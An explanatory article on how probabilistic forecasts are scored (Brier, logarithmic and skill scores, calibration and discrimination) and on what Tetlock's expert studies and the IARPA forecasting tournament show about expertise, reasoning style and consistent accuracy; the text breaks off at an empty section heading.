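# Who forecasts accurately: what prediction track records show about expertise, reasoning style and feedback

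## How a prediction is scored

Judgmental forecasting means predicting events by human reasoning instead of by a statistical model alone. Governments, investors and newspapers use it for questions such as whether a president will lose power, whether a border dispute will turn deadly or where the oil price will stand at the end of the year. Since the 1980s researchers have studied it by asking people for numerical probabilities and grading those probabilities once the outcomes are known, so any claim about who forecasts well depends on the grading method. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began much of this work, and many of the newer data come from forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same questions. Nearly all of this research concerns short-range predictions, which can be checked within about a year.

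### From an opinion to a record

Nobody can grade most predictions people make in public. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. A forecaster who appears to be wrong also has two standard excuses, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually.

Vague wording also misleads the people who have to act on it. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a roughly 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) says that the general who wrote the chiefs' report expected readers to take this as "not too good", while Kennedy allegedly took it as something better. Participants in a workshop run by Good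 Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, later put numbers on "fair chance". According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%, twice what the chiefs had meant.

To be scored, a prediction needs a question with a deadline, a rule fixed in advance for deciding the outcome, and a stated probability. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives examples from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. One question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or confidence vote, or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. The deadline stops forecasters from defending a wrong prediction by saying the event hasn't happened yet, and the list of ways he could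 leave office settles most disputes about what counts.

Rules of this kind can produce unpleasant surprises. Another question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn lethal by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, which was the base rate (how often such events had happened in past four-month periods), and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a shard of glass. Most people had probably pictured a different kind of clash, but the killing settled the question, and everyone who had given a low probability got a worse score.

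### The Brier score

The usual penalty is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier, a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, proposed for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Each possible outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The score for one forecast is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave, and the Brier score is the average over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 means the forecaster was certain of the right outcome every time, and 2 means the forecaster was certain of a wrong one every time.

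Mellers and colleagues give the example of a 90% forecast on a yes-or-no question. A 90% forecast that something will happen is also a 10% forecast that it will not, so the score adds the squared errors of both. If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62, a penalty 81 times as large.

On a yes-or-no question the two squared gaps are always equal, so many researchers count only one of them. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, and every score is half as large. The same forecast scores 0.01 or 0.81, depending on the outcome. A 50% forecast scores 0.5 on the longer scale and 0.25 on the shorter, so a score of 0.3 is respectable on the first but worse than coin-flipping on the second. Even specialists make mistakes here, as in an example from the 2019 chapter by Mellers and colleagues, where a forecaster gives Bashar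 al-Assad a 60% chance of staying in power in Syria. The chapter shows both squared terms but gives the scores as 0.16 and 0.36, when the sums are 0.32 and 0.72.

Squaring the gaps means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If someone thinks an event has an 80% chance, saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on the 0 to 1 scale. Saying 100% gives 0.20, because the forecast scores a full 1 in the one case in five when the event doesn't happen. Saying 60% also gives 0.20. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) gives the general formula. With a true probability q and a stated probability p, the expected score is p² − 2pq + q, which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term, (p − q)²,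 is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. An error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score, and an error of 30 points adds 0.09.

Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting website Metaculus describes a rule that awards people the probability they gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average and a dishonest 5% earns 0.80, so forecasters score better by exaggerating. Brier wrote that under his own rule, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

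Metaculus uses another proper score, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident errors far more heavily. Someone who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses a further 2.3 if wrong, and a forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity. The choice of rule could in principle change who comes out ahead, but it mattered little in the tournament data, where Mellers and colleagues found the same main effects with the logarithmic rule and with a third, more lenient one.

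Questions in that tournament stayed open for 102 days on average, and people change their minds in that time. Merkle and Hartman (2018) report in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the organisers scored the forecast standing on each day, averaged the days within a question, and then averaged the questions, so that a question lasting six months counted no more than one lasting a week. A wrong early forecast therefore keeps worsening the forecaster's score until it is corrected. As Murmann and Beisemann point out in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, the averaging ignores how early a good forecast arrived.

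Under any of these rules, a score on one question is very little evidence of skill. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the 0 to 2 scale for the China Sea question, the same score as a constant forecast of 15%, which may well have been a sensible estimate. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) estimates that even over 100 questions, if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, their scores must differ by more than 0.02 on the 0 to 1 scale before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

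### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

Two people can earn the same Brier score for different reasons, and the score splits into parts that show why. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the things a person calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (Many papers call it resolution.) Uncertainty reflects the questions and has nothing to do with the forecaster. It is largest when events happen half the time and zero when they always or never happen. The arithmetic is

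Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Miscalibration and discrimination are both calculated by grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. Miscalibration is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and how often its events happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between how often a group's events happened and how often events happened overall, also averaged over all forecasts. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency.

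A made-up record shows how the parts of the score work on the 0 to 1 scale. Someone makes ten forecasts, five at 80% and five at 20%. Four of the five "80%" events happen, and so does one of the five "20%" events. Eight forecasts miss by 0.2 and score 0.04 each, while two miss by 0.8 and score 0.64 each. The total is 1.6, or 0.16 per forecast. A second person who says 50% to all ten questions scores 0.25 per forecast. A third person who makes the same picks as the first, but states them as certainties of 100% and 0%, scores 0.20 per forecast.

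| Forecasts on the same ten questions | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Five of the ten events happened, so the person who said 50% throughout is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are useless because they do not separate one event from another. The person who spoke in certainties separated the events exactly as well as the original forecaster and was "right" eight times out of ten, but overconfidence worsened the score by 0.04. Counting only hits and misses would not distinguish this person from the original forecaster.

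This is straightforward for rain, which is the same kind of event every day, but political questions vary more. Merkle and Hartman note that a base rate for "the first listed answer" means little when one question concerns a stock index and the next a disease count. To get around this, they shuffle the order of the answers many times and average the results, which pushes the base rate of yes-or-no questions towards an artificial 50%. The overall score is unaffected, but calibration and discrimination figures from a tournament with mixed questions depend partly on the analyst's choices. Comparisons between people who answered the same questions are therefore more trustworthy than the figures themselves.

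### Why calibration does not prove expertise

Calibration is the most admired part of the score and the easiest to achieve without knowing anything. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Over any even number of days, both are perfectly calibrated, but on the 0 to 1 scale the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25.

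A theorem supports this extreme example. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather. The procedure uses only the record of past forecasts and outcomes, so calibration alone is a poor test of whether a forecaster knows any meteorology.

Foster and Hart describe forecasting as two separate tasks, sorting days into bins of similar days and labelling each bin with a number. Expertise lies in the sorting. Someone who said 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one would sort the days perfectly but label them wrongly, and would score 0.0625, far better than the 0.25 of a calibrated forecaster who always said 50%. Wrong labels are also easy to correct. If it has rained on only 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, a listener can read "70%" as "40%". Foster and Hart prove that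 replacing each forecast with the frequency observed so far for that same forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by at least the forecaster's miscalibration. No such correction can sort the days for a forecaster who has put them all in one bin. They advise testing experts by the Brier score, which covers both tasks.

Calibration still matters, because a listener who doesn't know a forecaster's record can't adjust for overconfidence, and relying on a "90%" that really means 70% can do real damage. But anyone who claims to be well calibrated should also be asked about discrimination. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff log predictions, examined its own record on both. Of 2,850 predictions, 743 had come due, and these had a Brier score of 0.217 on the 0 to 1 scale, somewhat better than the 0.25 for chance. The organisation credited most of that result to good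 calibration and saw more room for improvement in discrimination.

### Baselines and scoring against other people

"Better than chance" is the lowest of several standards. Chance means giving every answer the same probability, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. A base-rate forecaster knows how often such events happen and gives that frequency every time. In Brier's original illustration, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on the 0 to 2 scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, and forecasting 50% would have scored 0.5.

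The difference is large when events are rare. If one event in ten happens, a person who always says 10% scores 0.09 on the 0 to 1 scale and easily beats chance without knowing anything about individual cases. Many analysts therefore report a skill score, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* describes as a forecaster's performance relative to a reference forecast. The usual formula is one minus the ratio of the two Brier scores. Measured against the base rate, the 80%-and-20% forecaster gets 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 0.36.

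The same arithmetic makes raw scores from different sets of questions nearly impossible to compare. Hoessly simulated two medical prediction problems, scored so that lower is better. On the harder one, a forecaster who knew every patient's true risk had a median score of 0.168. On the easier one, a forecaster who overstated every risk by ten percentage points had a median score of 0.064.

Mixing hard and easy questions in one set can also distort comparisons between forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a set with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin-flips scores about 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but improves moderately on the coin-flips, from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and appears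 to be better.

Tournaments make this worse by letting people choose what to answer. Participants in the Good Judgment Project had to forecast at least 25 questions a year to be paid, but they picked which ones, so a person could have earned a good average by choosing questions whose answers were nearly certain. People who forecast late also have an advantage unless the scoring adjusts for timing. In the second year, untrained people working alone averaged 0.46 on the 0 to 2 scale for forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.26 for those made in its last.

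Comparing forecasters with others who answered the same question adjusts for how hard the question was. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the standardized Brier score that much of the tournament research uses. It is a forecaster's average score on one question minus the comparison group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If the group averages 0.60 on a hard question, with a standard deviation of 0.20, a member who scores 0.40 has a standardized score of −1. Negative scores are better than the group's average. If the group averages 0.02 on an easy question, a member who scores 0.02 has a standardized score of 0.

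A tougher comparison is between each forecast and the crowd's estimate. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score of the local crowd median, computed from the preceding 11 forecasts by different people, to adjust for both difficulty and timing. The crowd is hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel when many estimates are combined. Metaculus reports that its combined forecast is better than most of the forecasters who contribute to it.

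Some scoreboards estimate each question's difficulty and adjust scores for it. ForecastBench, a public leaderboard for AI forecasting systems, used an adjusted Brier score until March 2026, when it switched to a "Brier Index". *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) defines the index as 100 × (1 − √S), where S is the average adjusted score, so higher is better. Without the difficulty adjustment, saying 50% every time gives 50, and the 0.16 from the ten-forecast example becomes 60. The conversion did not change the order of the leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*.

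Relative scores depend on the strength of the comparison group. An average member of a strong group may forecast better than the best member of a weak one but get a worse standardized score. The adjustment also leaves out some of what question choice can reveal about skill. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good forecasters tend to take on more questions than bad ones, so the questions a person skips are weak evidence about skill.

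## Twenty years of experts' political forecasts

Philip Tetlock began asking experts for political forecasts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The average expert did slightly better than chance, although the book is best known for the claim that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Some simple statistical rules did better than the average expert, and an expert's style of reasoning was a better guide to accuracy than degrees, experience or fame.

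### The experts and their questions

The 284 participants included people from universities, government and think tanks. According to a press account quoted in *the dismal performance* (2010), 96% of them had postgraduate training. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, Collins writes that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. Tetlock's questions included whether apartheid would end peacefully in South Africa, whether Quebec would secede from Canada and whether the dot-com bubble would burst. Experts answered questions both within their specialism and far outside it.

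Each question had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it. Economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so ratings of 7, 2 and 1 meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

This format explains why two totals circulate for the same study. The press account gives 82,361 predictions, while Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give some 28,000 in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. Each answer to a three-option question contains three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450. The larger figure therefore counts probabilities, and the smaller one counts answered questions, about 97 per expert.

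Most of the questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). Both specialists and generalists were less accurate over longer periods. The study's overall average therefore probably slightly understates how accurate the same people could have been over a few months, the range of most later tournaments.

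### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical forecasters. The "chimpanzee" gave each of the three outcomes a 33% probability. Other rules used base rates or assumed that each case's recent past would continue. The most elaborate were autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a variable from its own earlier values and those of related variables. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a blog post about the book, lists the results on a composite score that puts the average expert at zero.

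| Forecaster or rule | Accuracy score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Base rates from the recent past, two versions | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Equal probabilities (the "chimpanzee") | −0.01 |
| Average expert | 0 |
| Base rates for the whole period, including the years to be predicted | 0 |
| Extrapolation from the particular case, two versions | 0.025 and 0.035 |
| Autoregressive distributed lag models | 0.07 |

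The average expert scored 0.01 better than the chimpanzee benchmark and 0.07 worse than the best models. Tetlock reported that the best human forecasters could hardly account for more than 20% of the variation in outcomes, while these models accounted for 47% on average.

Experts lost to some simple rules, but not all. They beat both rules based on recent base rates and tied with a third that had an unfair advantage because it used the future frequencies of events. The rules that beat them predicted that the recent history of each case would continue. Tetlock's remarks to Knowledge at Wharton suggest why this works. He says people generally expect more change in the short term than there is.

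The experts were also overconfident. In the same interview, Tetlock says events they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time, and he calls this overconfidence the book's major finding.

### What the chimpanzee comparison means

The study's comparison of experts with a dart-throwing chimpanzee became better known than its comparison of experts with models. The press account in *the dismal performance* even says that the "vast majority" of experts did worse than chance, but Tetlock and Gardner write that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing. During the Brexit campaign, the British politician Michael Gove cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving the European Union. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours, in *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, that this was "a somewhat dangerous misreading". In their 2023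 paper, Tetlock and colleagues say explicitly that the study did not show that experts were no better than dart-tossing chimps.

The image is also misleading because the book's chimpanzee gives every outcome the same probability, while a real dart-thrower would pick one. On a three-option question, giving each outcome 33% always scores 0.67 on the Brier scale from 0 to 2. A forecaster who picked one outcome at random and called it certain would score 0 a third of the time and 2 when wrong, for an average of 1.33.

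An expert can therefore know something about a subject and still score worse than the chimpanzee. Suppose an expert's favoured outcome happens half the time, well above the one in three expected by chance. If the expert always puts 90% on the favourite and 5% on each of the two alternatives, the average score is 0.87, worse than the chimpanzee's 0.67. Putting 50% on the same favourites and 25% on each alternative would give 0.63, which beats the chimpanzee. Losing to the chimpanzee can result from overconfidence as well as ignorance, and Tetlock's experts were often overconfident.

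### Knowledge and fame

The study's one major comparison with ordinary people tested psychology majors at Berkeley, whose forecasts were far less accurate than the experts' and worse than chance. Some knowledge of politics clearly helps, or at least keeps people from guessing confidently about things they know nothing about.

Beyond that point, more knowledge made little difference. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields who answered the same questions. Accuracy was not significantly related to years of experience, whether experts worked in academia, or even whether they had access to classified information. Collins interprets this to mean that subject knowledge raised experts' confidence more than their accuracy.

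Tetlock saw no reason, given these results, to think that contributors to top journals were any better at "reading" emerging situations than journalists or attentive readers of the *New York Times*. Menand quotes this conclusion in *Everybody's an Expert*, his review for the *New Yorker*. The comparison with *Times* readers began as a colleague's offhand remark over lunch, as Tetlock recalls in Edge (2015). It is a loose comparison. The people standing in for the well-read amateur were mostly experts answering outside their own field, and nearly everyone in the sample had postgraduate training, so they were much better informed than most newspaper readers.

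The evidence that famous experts forecast worse is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports a mild negative correlation between fame and accuracy. This was the strongest link between accuracy and anything in the experts' backgrounds, but the same post says that none of those links was statistically significant. Tetlock also found, in a passage Menand quotes, that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who worked in obscurity. He explains this by saying that broadcasters prefer guests who claim to know more than they do, so appearing on television need not harm anyone's judgment. The correlation between fame and accuracy is too weak to support much of a conclusion about any particular famous expert.

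### Foxes and hedgehogs

Reasoning style had the clearest relationship with accuracy. Tetlock described experts as foxes or hedgehogs, labels he took from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin had borrowed them from the Greek poet Archilochus, who wrote that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Foxes drew on several traditions, accepted contradictions and doubted grand theories. Hedgehogs worked within one tradition and tried to extend its central idea to everything, whether that idea was free markets, socialism or environmental collapse.

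Tetlock placed the experts on this scale by asking how they reasoned, separately from what they believed. The labels describe the two ends of a continuum, and the groups overlapped. On the composite score in the table above, foxes got 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025. That gap of 0.04 is four times the gap between the average expert and the chimpanzee. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination, so they weren't ahead merely because they hedged. The best foxes' forecasts accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' forecasts for less than 7%. As a group, foxes still scored below both versions of case-specific extrapolation.

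Foxes forecast more accurately inside their specialism than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast less accurately inside theirs. One plausible reason is that a person with a favourite theory and a lot of facts can always find some facts that fit. Being on the left or the right had no significant effect on accuracy. Extremists did far worse than moderates among hedgehogs, but there was little difference between the two among foxes.

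When Tetlock averaged the forecasts within each group, the hedgehog average was about as accurate as the fox average. The hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the fox average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs made large errors in opposite directions, which cancelled out, so a group of hedgehogs who disagree may be worth consulting even if each is a poor guide alone.

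Scenario exercises, which are supposed to open people's minds, made foxes' forecasts less accurate. Tetlock divided the possible futures of Canada, including its breakup, into many scenarios involving separatist election wins, referendum results and economic downturns, and asked experts for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 among foxes. Hedgehogs dismissed the scenarios that didn't fit their theories and scored about the same as before. Foxes took too many unlikely scenarios seriously, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level even after they had adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1.

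These findings are correlational, because Tetlock could not assign experts to a thinking style. The later tournaments tested the link between thinking style and accuracy again, with other people and other measures. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Tetlock co-wrote, proposes that historians predict what unopened archives contain and then check. It repeats the finding that hedgehogs did no better than random guessing and that foxes had modest foresight, but it adds no new forecasts. According to the paper, it is unclear whether foxes are also better at predicting the past.

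### How experts reacted to surprises

Tetlock also looked at what experts did when events went against them. He judged them by Bayes' rule, which specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. The rule requires three numbers: how confident the expert was in a view of the world, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the view was wrong.

Collins reports that surprised foxes changed their confidence by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In an invented example, an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives some event a 20% chance, while the rival theory gives it 60%. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 57%, a drop of 23 percentage points. A typical fox would end up at about 66% and a typical hedgehog at about 76%. In some of the exercises,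 hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

When their forecasts failed, many experts gave the two standard excuses, that the event had almost happened or that it was still to come. Others said that they had made "the right mistake", because overestimating a danger is safer than underestimating it. Tetlock heard the same defences in the argument over the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when supporters of the invasion said that the missing weapons would turn up eventually or that it had been prudent to assume the worst.

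None of these excuses is absurd, since some events are close calls and some errors do more harm than others. But the experts wanted credit for their own near misses, and almost none of them gave it to rivals whose predictions nearly came true. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for the hedgehogs' defences, but no adjustment closed the gap with the foxes. Collins points out that even in the long run only a few of the hedgehogs could turn out to be right, because they believed in incompatible long-run trends.

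Many experts also later recalled giving higher probabilities to what had happened than they actually had, though foxes did this less. Someone who misremembers a bad forecast as a good one can't learn from the mistake, which is a practical reason to write down the probability at the time.

### Were the questions unfair to experts?

The economist Bryan Caplan admired the book but thought it underrated experts. He first objected in a 2005 Econlib post, complaining of severe selection in Tetlock's sample. He developed the argument in a review for the journal *Critical Review*, which he summarises in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*. He argues that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps".

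Caplan thought Tetlock's questions were too hard in one way and too easy in another. They were too hard because Tetlock deliberately left out what he called dumb questions, which any expert can answer and on which experts would have beaten random guessing by a wide margin. They were too easy because Tetlock sorted the possible answers into three sensible ranges. This ruled out absurd predictions, such as growth of a million per cent, so random guessing benefited from knowledge built into the options. Caplan also thought that, given how badly the undergraduates had done, Tetlock did too little to stop populists from using the book.

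Caplan is right that how far experts beat the chimpanzee, which stands for chance, depends heavily on which questions are asked, so no single margin can measure how much experts know. His argument is a much weaker defence of experts in the other comparisons, because adding easy questions would also raise the scores of people from neighbouring fields and of rules that predict more of the same. Collins makes the related point that neither chimpanzees nor undergraduates are the right standard when simple extrapolation is available, and the experts did badly against extrapolation. He partly excuses them because they were filling in a survey with little at stake and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads.

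*Critical Review* returned to Tetlock's book in a 2010 symposium. In *Judging Judgment*, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2010) accepted that experts forecast poorly but questioned why anyone had expected them to do better. He argued that experts train to accumulate facts, and that Tetlock had chosen them for that knowledge rather than for any method of turning it into predictions. A specialist on China may know less about the future of human rights there than someone who studies why governments in general tighten or loosen their control. He added that few quantitative analysts work in these fields, so general theories, the hedgehog's approach, had hardly been tested fairly.

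As evidence he pointed to hundreds of published forecasts from formal models of bargaining, many of them his own. The record he describes is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. His model did better in a 1994 comparison on European Union decisions, but the alternatives did better in a larger and more demanding test in 2006. A newer version of his model then outperformed those alternatives on the same 2006 data, though this is a weaker test than predicting new decisions. Still, his argument agrees with Tetlock's own finding that statistical models beat the experts, and he identifies a real gap in the study, which compared people much more thoroughly than methods.

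Another contributor argued that experts agree on much that is useful for public policy, and that politicians ignore it in favour of whichever extreme view suits them. A test built from disputed questions would miss that agreement.

Tetlock has made concessions about how people read the book, but not about hedgehogs. When the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, Gardner and Tetlock replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011) that the book or the symposium had already considered each of his defences. In later work, Tetlock accepts much of Caplan's premise about the difficulty of questions. He and his co-authors now argue that a fair test of expertise needs questions in a "Goldilocks zone", neither so hard that nobody can show any skill nor so easy that everyone looks skilled.

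### Forecasts over 25 years

In a small side project in 1988, Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same thing, along with 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, and the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and his co-authors counted people as specialists if they said they had worked on the subject professionally. This gave them 4 proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and 9 specialists on borders.

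The results differed sharply between the two topics. The figures below average the three time spans and use the 0 to 1 Brier scale.

| Group | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation: specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.078 |
| Nuclear proliferation: others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.076 |
| Borders and secession: specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.128 |
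| Borders and secession: others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.128 |

Proliferation specialists had twice the discrimination of the others, which accounted for nearly all of their advantage. On average, they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India, the three countries that went on to test weapons, a 71% to 75% chance of proliferation over 25 years, while the others gave them 51% to 54%. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others, so they had not simply predicted proliferation everywhere. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

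The proliferation specialists' accuracy also fell less than the others' as forecasts looked further ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to commentators, measures accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Between 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the specialists' score fell from 0.98 to 0.97, while the others' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

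Tetlock and his co-authors favour an explanation from one of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, that expertise should help most where causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. Building a bomb requires certain technology and a government that wants one badly enough to accept sanctions, whereas borders change for too many different local reasons. Tetlock and his co-authors also suggest that the better proliferation forecasters were probably foxes, but this is a guess because the side project never measured thinking style.

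The positive result depends on only three countries that changed status. The analysis counts Pakistan and North Korea twice, because both samples answered questions about them, and then again at different time spans. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, which makes the evidence from three countries look stronger than it is. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and used a scale with nothing between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues list most of these weaknesses and call the study a proof of concept. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, the specialists still scored better.

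In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. Had there been such an attack, they would have scored 0.85 against the others' 0.73, and higher scores are worse. A single outcome cannot show which group had the more sensible estimate. Their longer-range forecasts hardly differed. Specialists gave a 29% chance of nuclear use by 2047 and the others 30%, so knowing which group had been more accurate so far would not help anyone choose between them.

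## Whose accuracy lasted in forecasting tournaments

Tetlock's experts mostly forecast events one to five years away. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament whose questions usually closed within a few months. Many people answered dozens of questions each, enough for researchers to check whether those who forecast well at first kept doing so. Past scores predicted later accuracy to a useful degree, and did so better than tests of intelligence, knowledge or thinking style.

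### The IARPA tournament

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, trace the tournament to a National Academy of Sciences report that urged intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts. Five university-based teams competed, each recruiting its own forecasters and combining their answers in its own way. IARPA chose the questions, so no team could pick ones that suited it. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, report that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions in total.

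The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock started with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Their average age was 36, 83% were men and 64% had some postgraduate training. The project paid them $150 for the first year and $250 for the second if they answered enough questions, and rewarded accuracy only with a place on a leaderboard.

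One question asked whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012. Others asked whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011 and who would win Taiwan's next presidential election. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time before a question closed. The project also randomly assigned forecasters to take a short course in probability or not, and to work alone or in a team.

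### Consistency across questions

Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. They left out the top performers, whom the project had moved into separate teams, but including them did not change the results. The 743 answered an average of 121 of the 199 questions. Their mean Brier score was 0.30 on the 0 to 2 scale, compared with 0.53 for chance. The chance score was slightly worse than 0.5 because some questions had more than two answers. On 75% of days, their current forecast favoured the outcome that happened, compared with 47% for guessing.

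Tournament forecasters beat chance by far more than Tetlock's experts had, but this does not show that they were better at forecasting, because their questions closed sooner and they could revise their answers as the deadline approached.

A better test of skill is whether the same people kept coming out ahead. Mellers and colleagues adjusted scores for the difficulty of each question, then measured how consistent a person's scores were across questions. Their measure, Cronbach's alpha, is about 0 if scores are pure luck and 1 if they are perfectly consistent, and it came to 0.88. Alpha rises with the number of questions, so over 121 questions an average correlation of only about 0.06 between pairs of questions is enough to produce that figure.

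The researchers also ranked everyone after the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had attempted about 15 of them on average. They followed the best 100 and the worst 100 through the remaining 174 questions. The early leaders stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations of the scores on a single question. This is a large gap, because people's averages over the whole tournament varied much less than scores on single questions, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

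Working conditions may explain part of the gap. Forecasters in teams were more accurate than those working alone, and people stayed in their first-year condition if it continued into the second year. Someone who did well early because of helpful teammates would often have had teammates later too.

Whatever its source, the advantage was fairly general. People who did well on yes-or-no questions also tended to do well on questions with several answers, and accuracy carried over similarly between regions of the world and between short and long questions. In each comparison, a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. This fits Tetlock's earlier finding that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields.

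### From one season to the next

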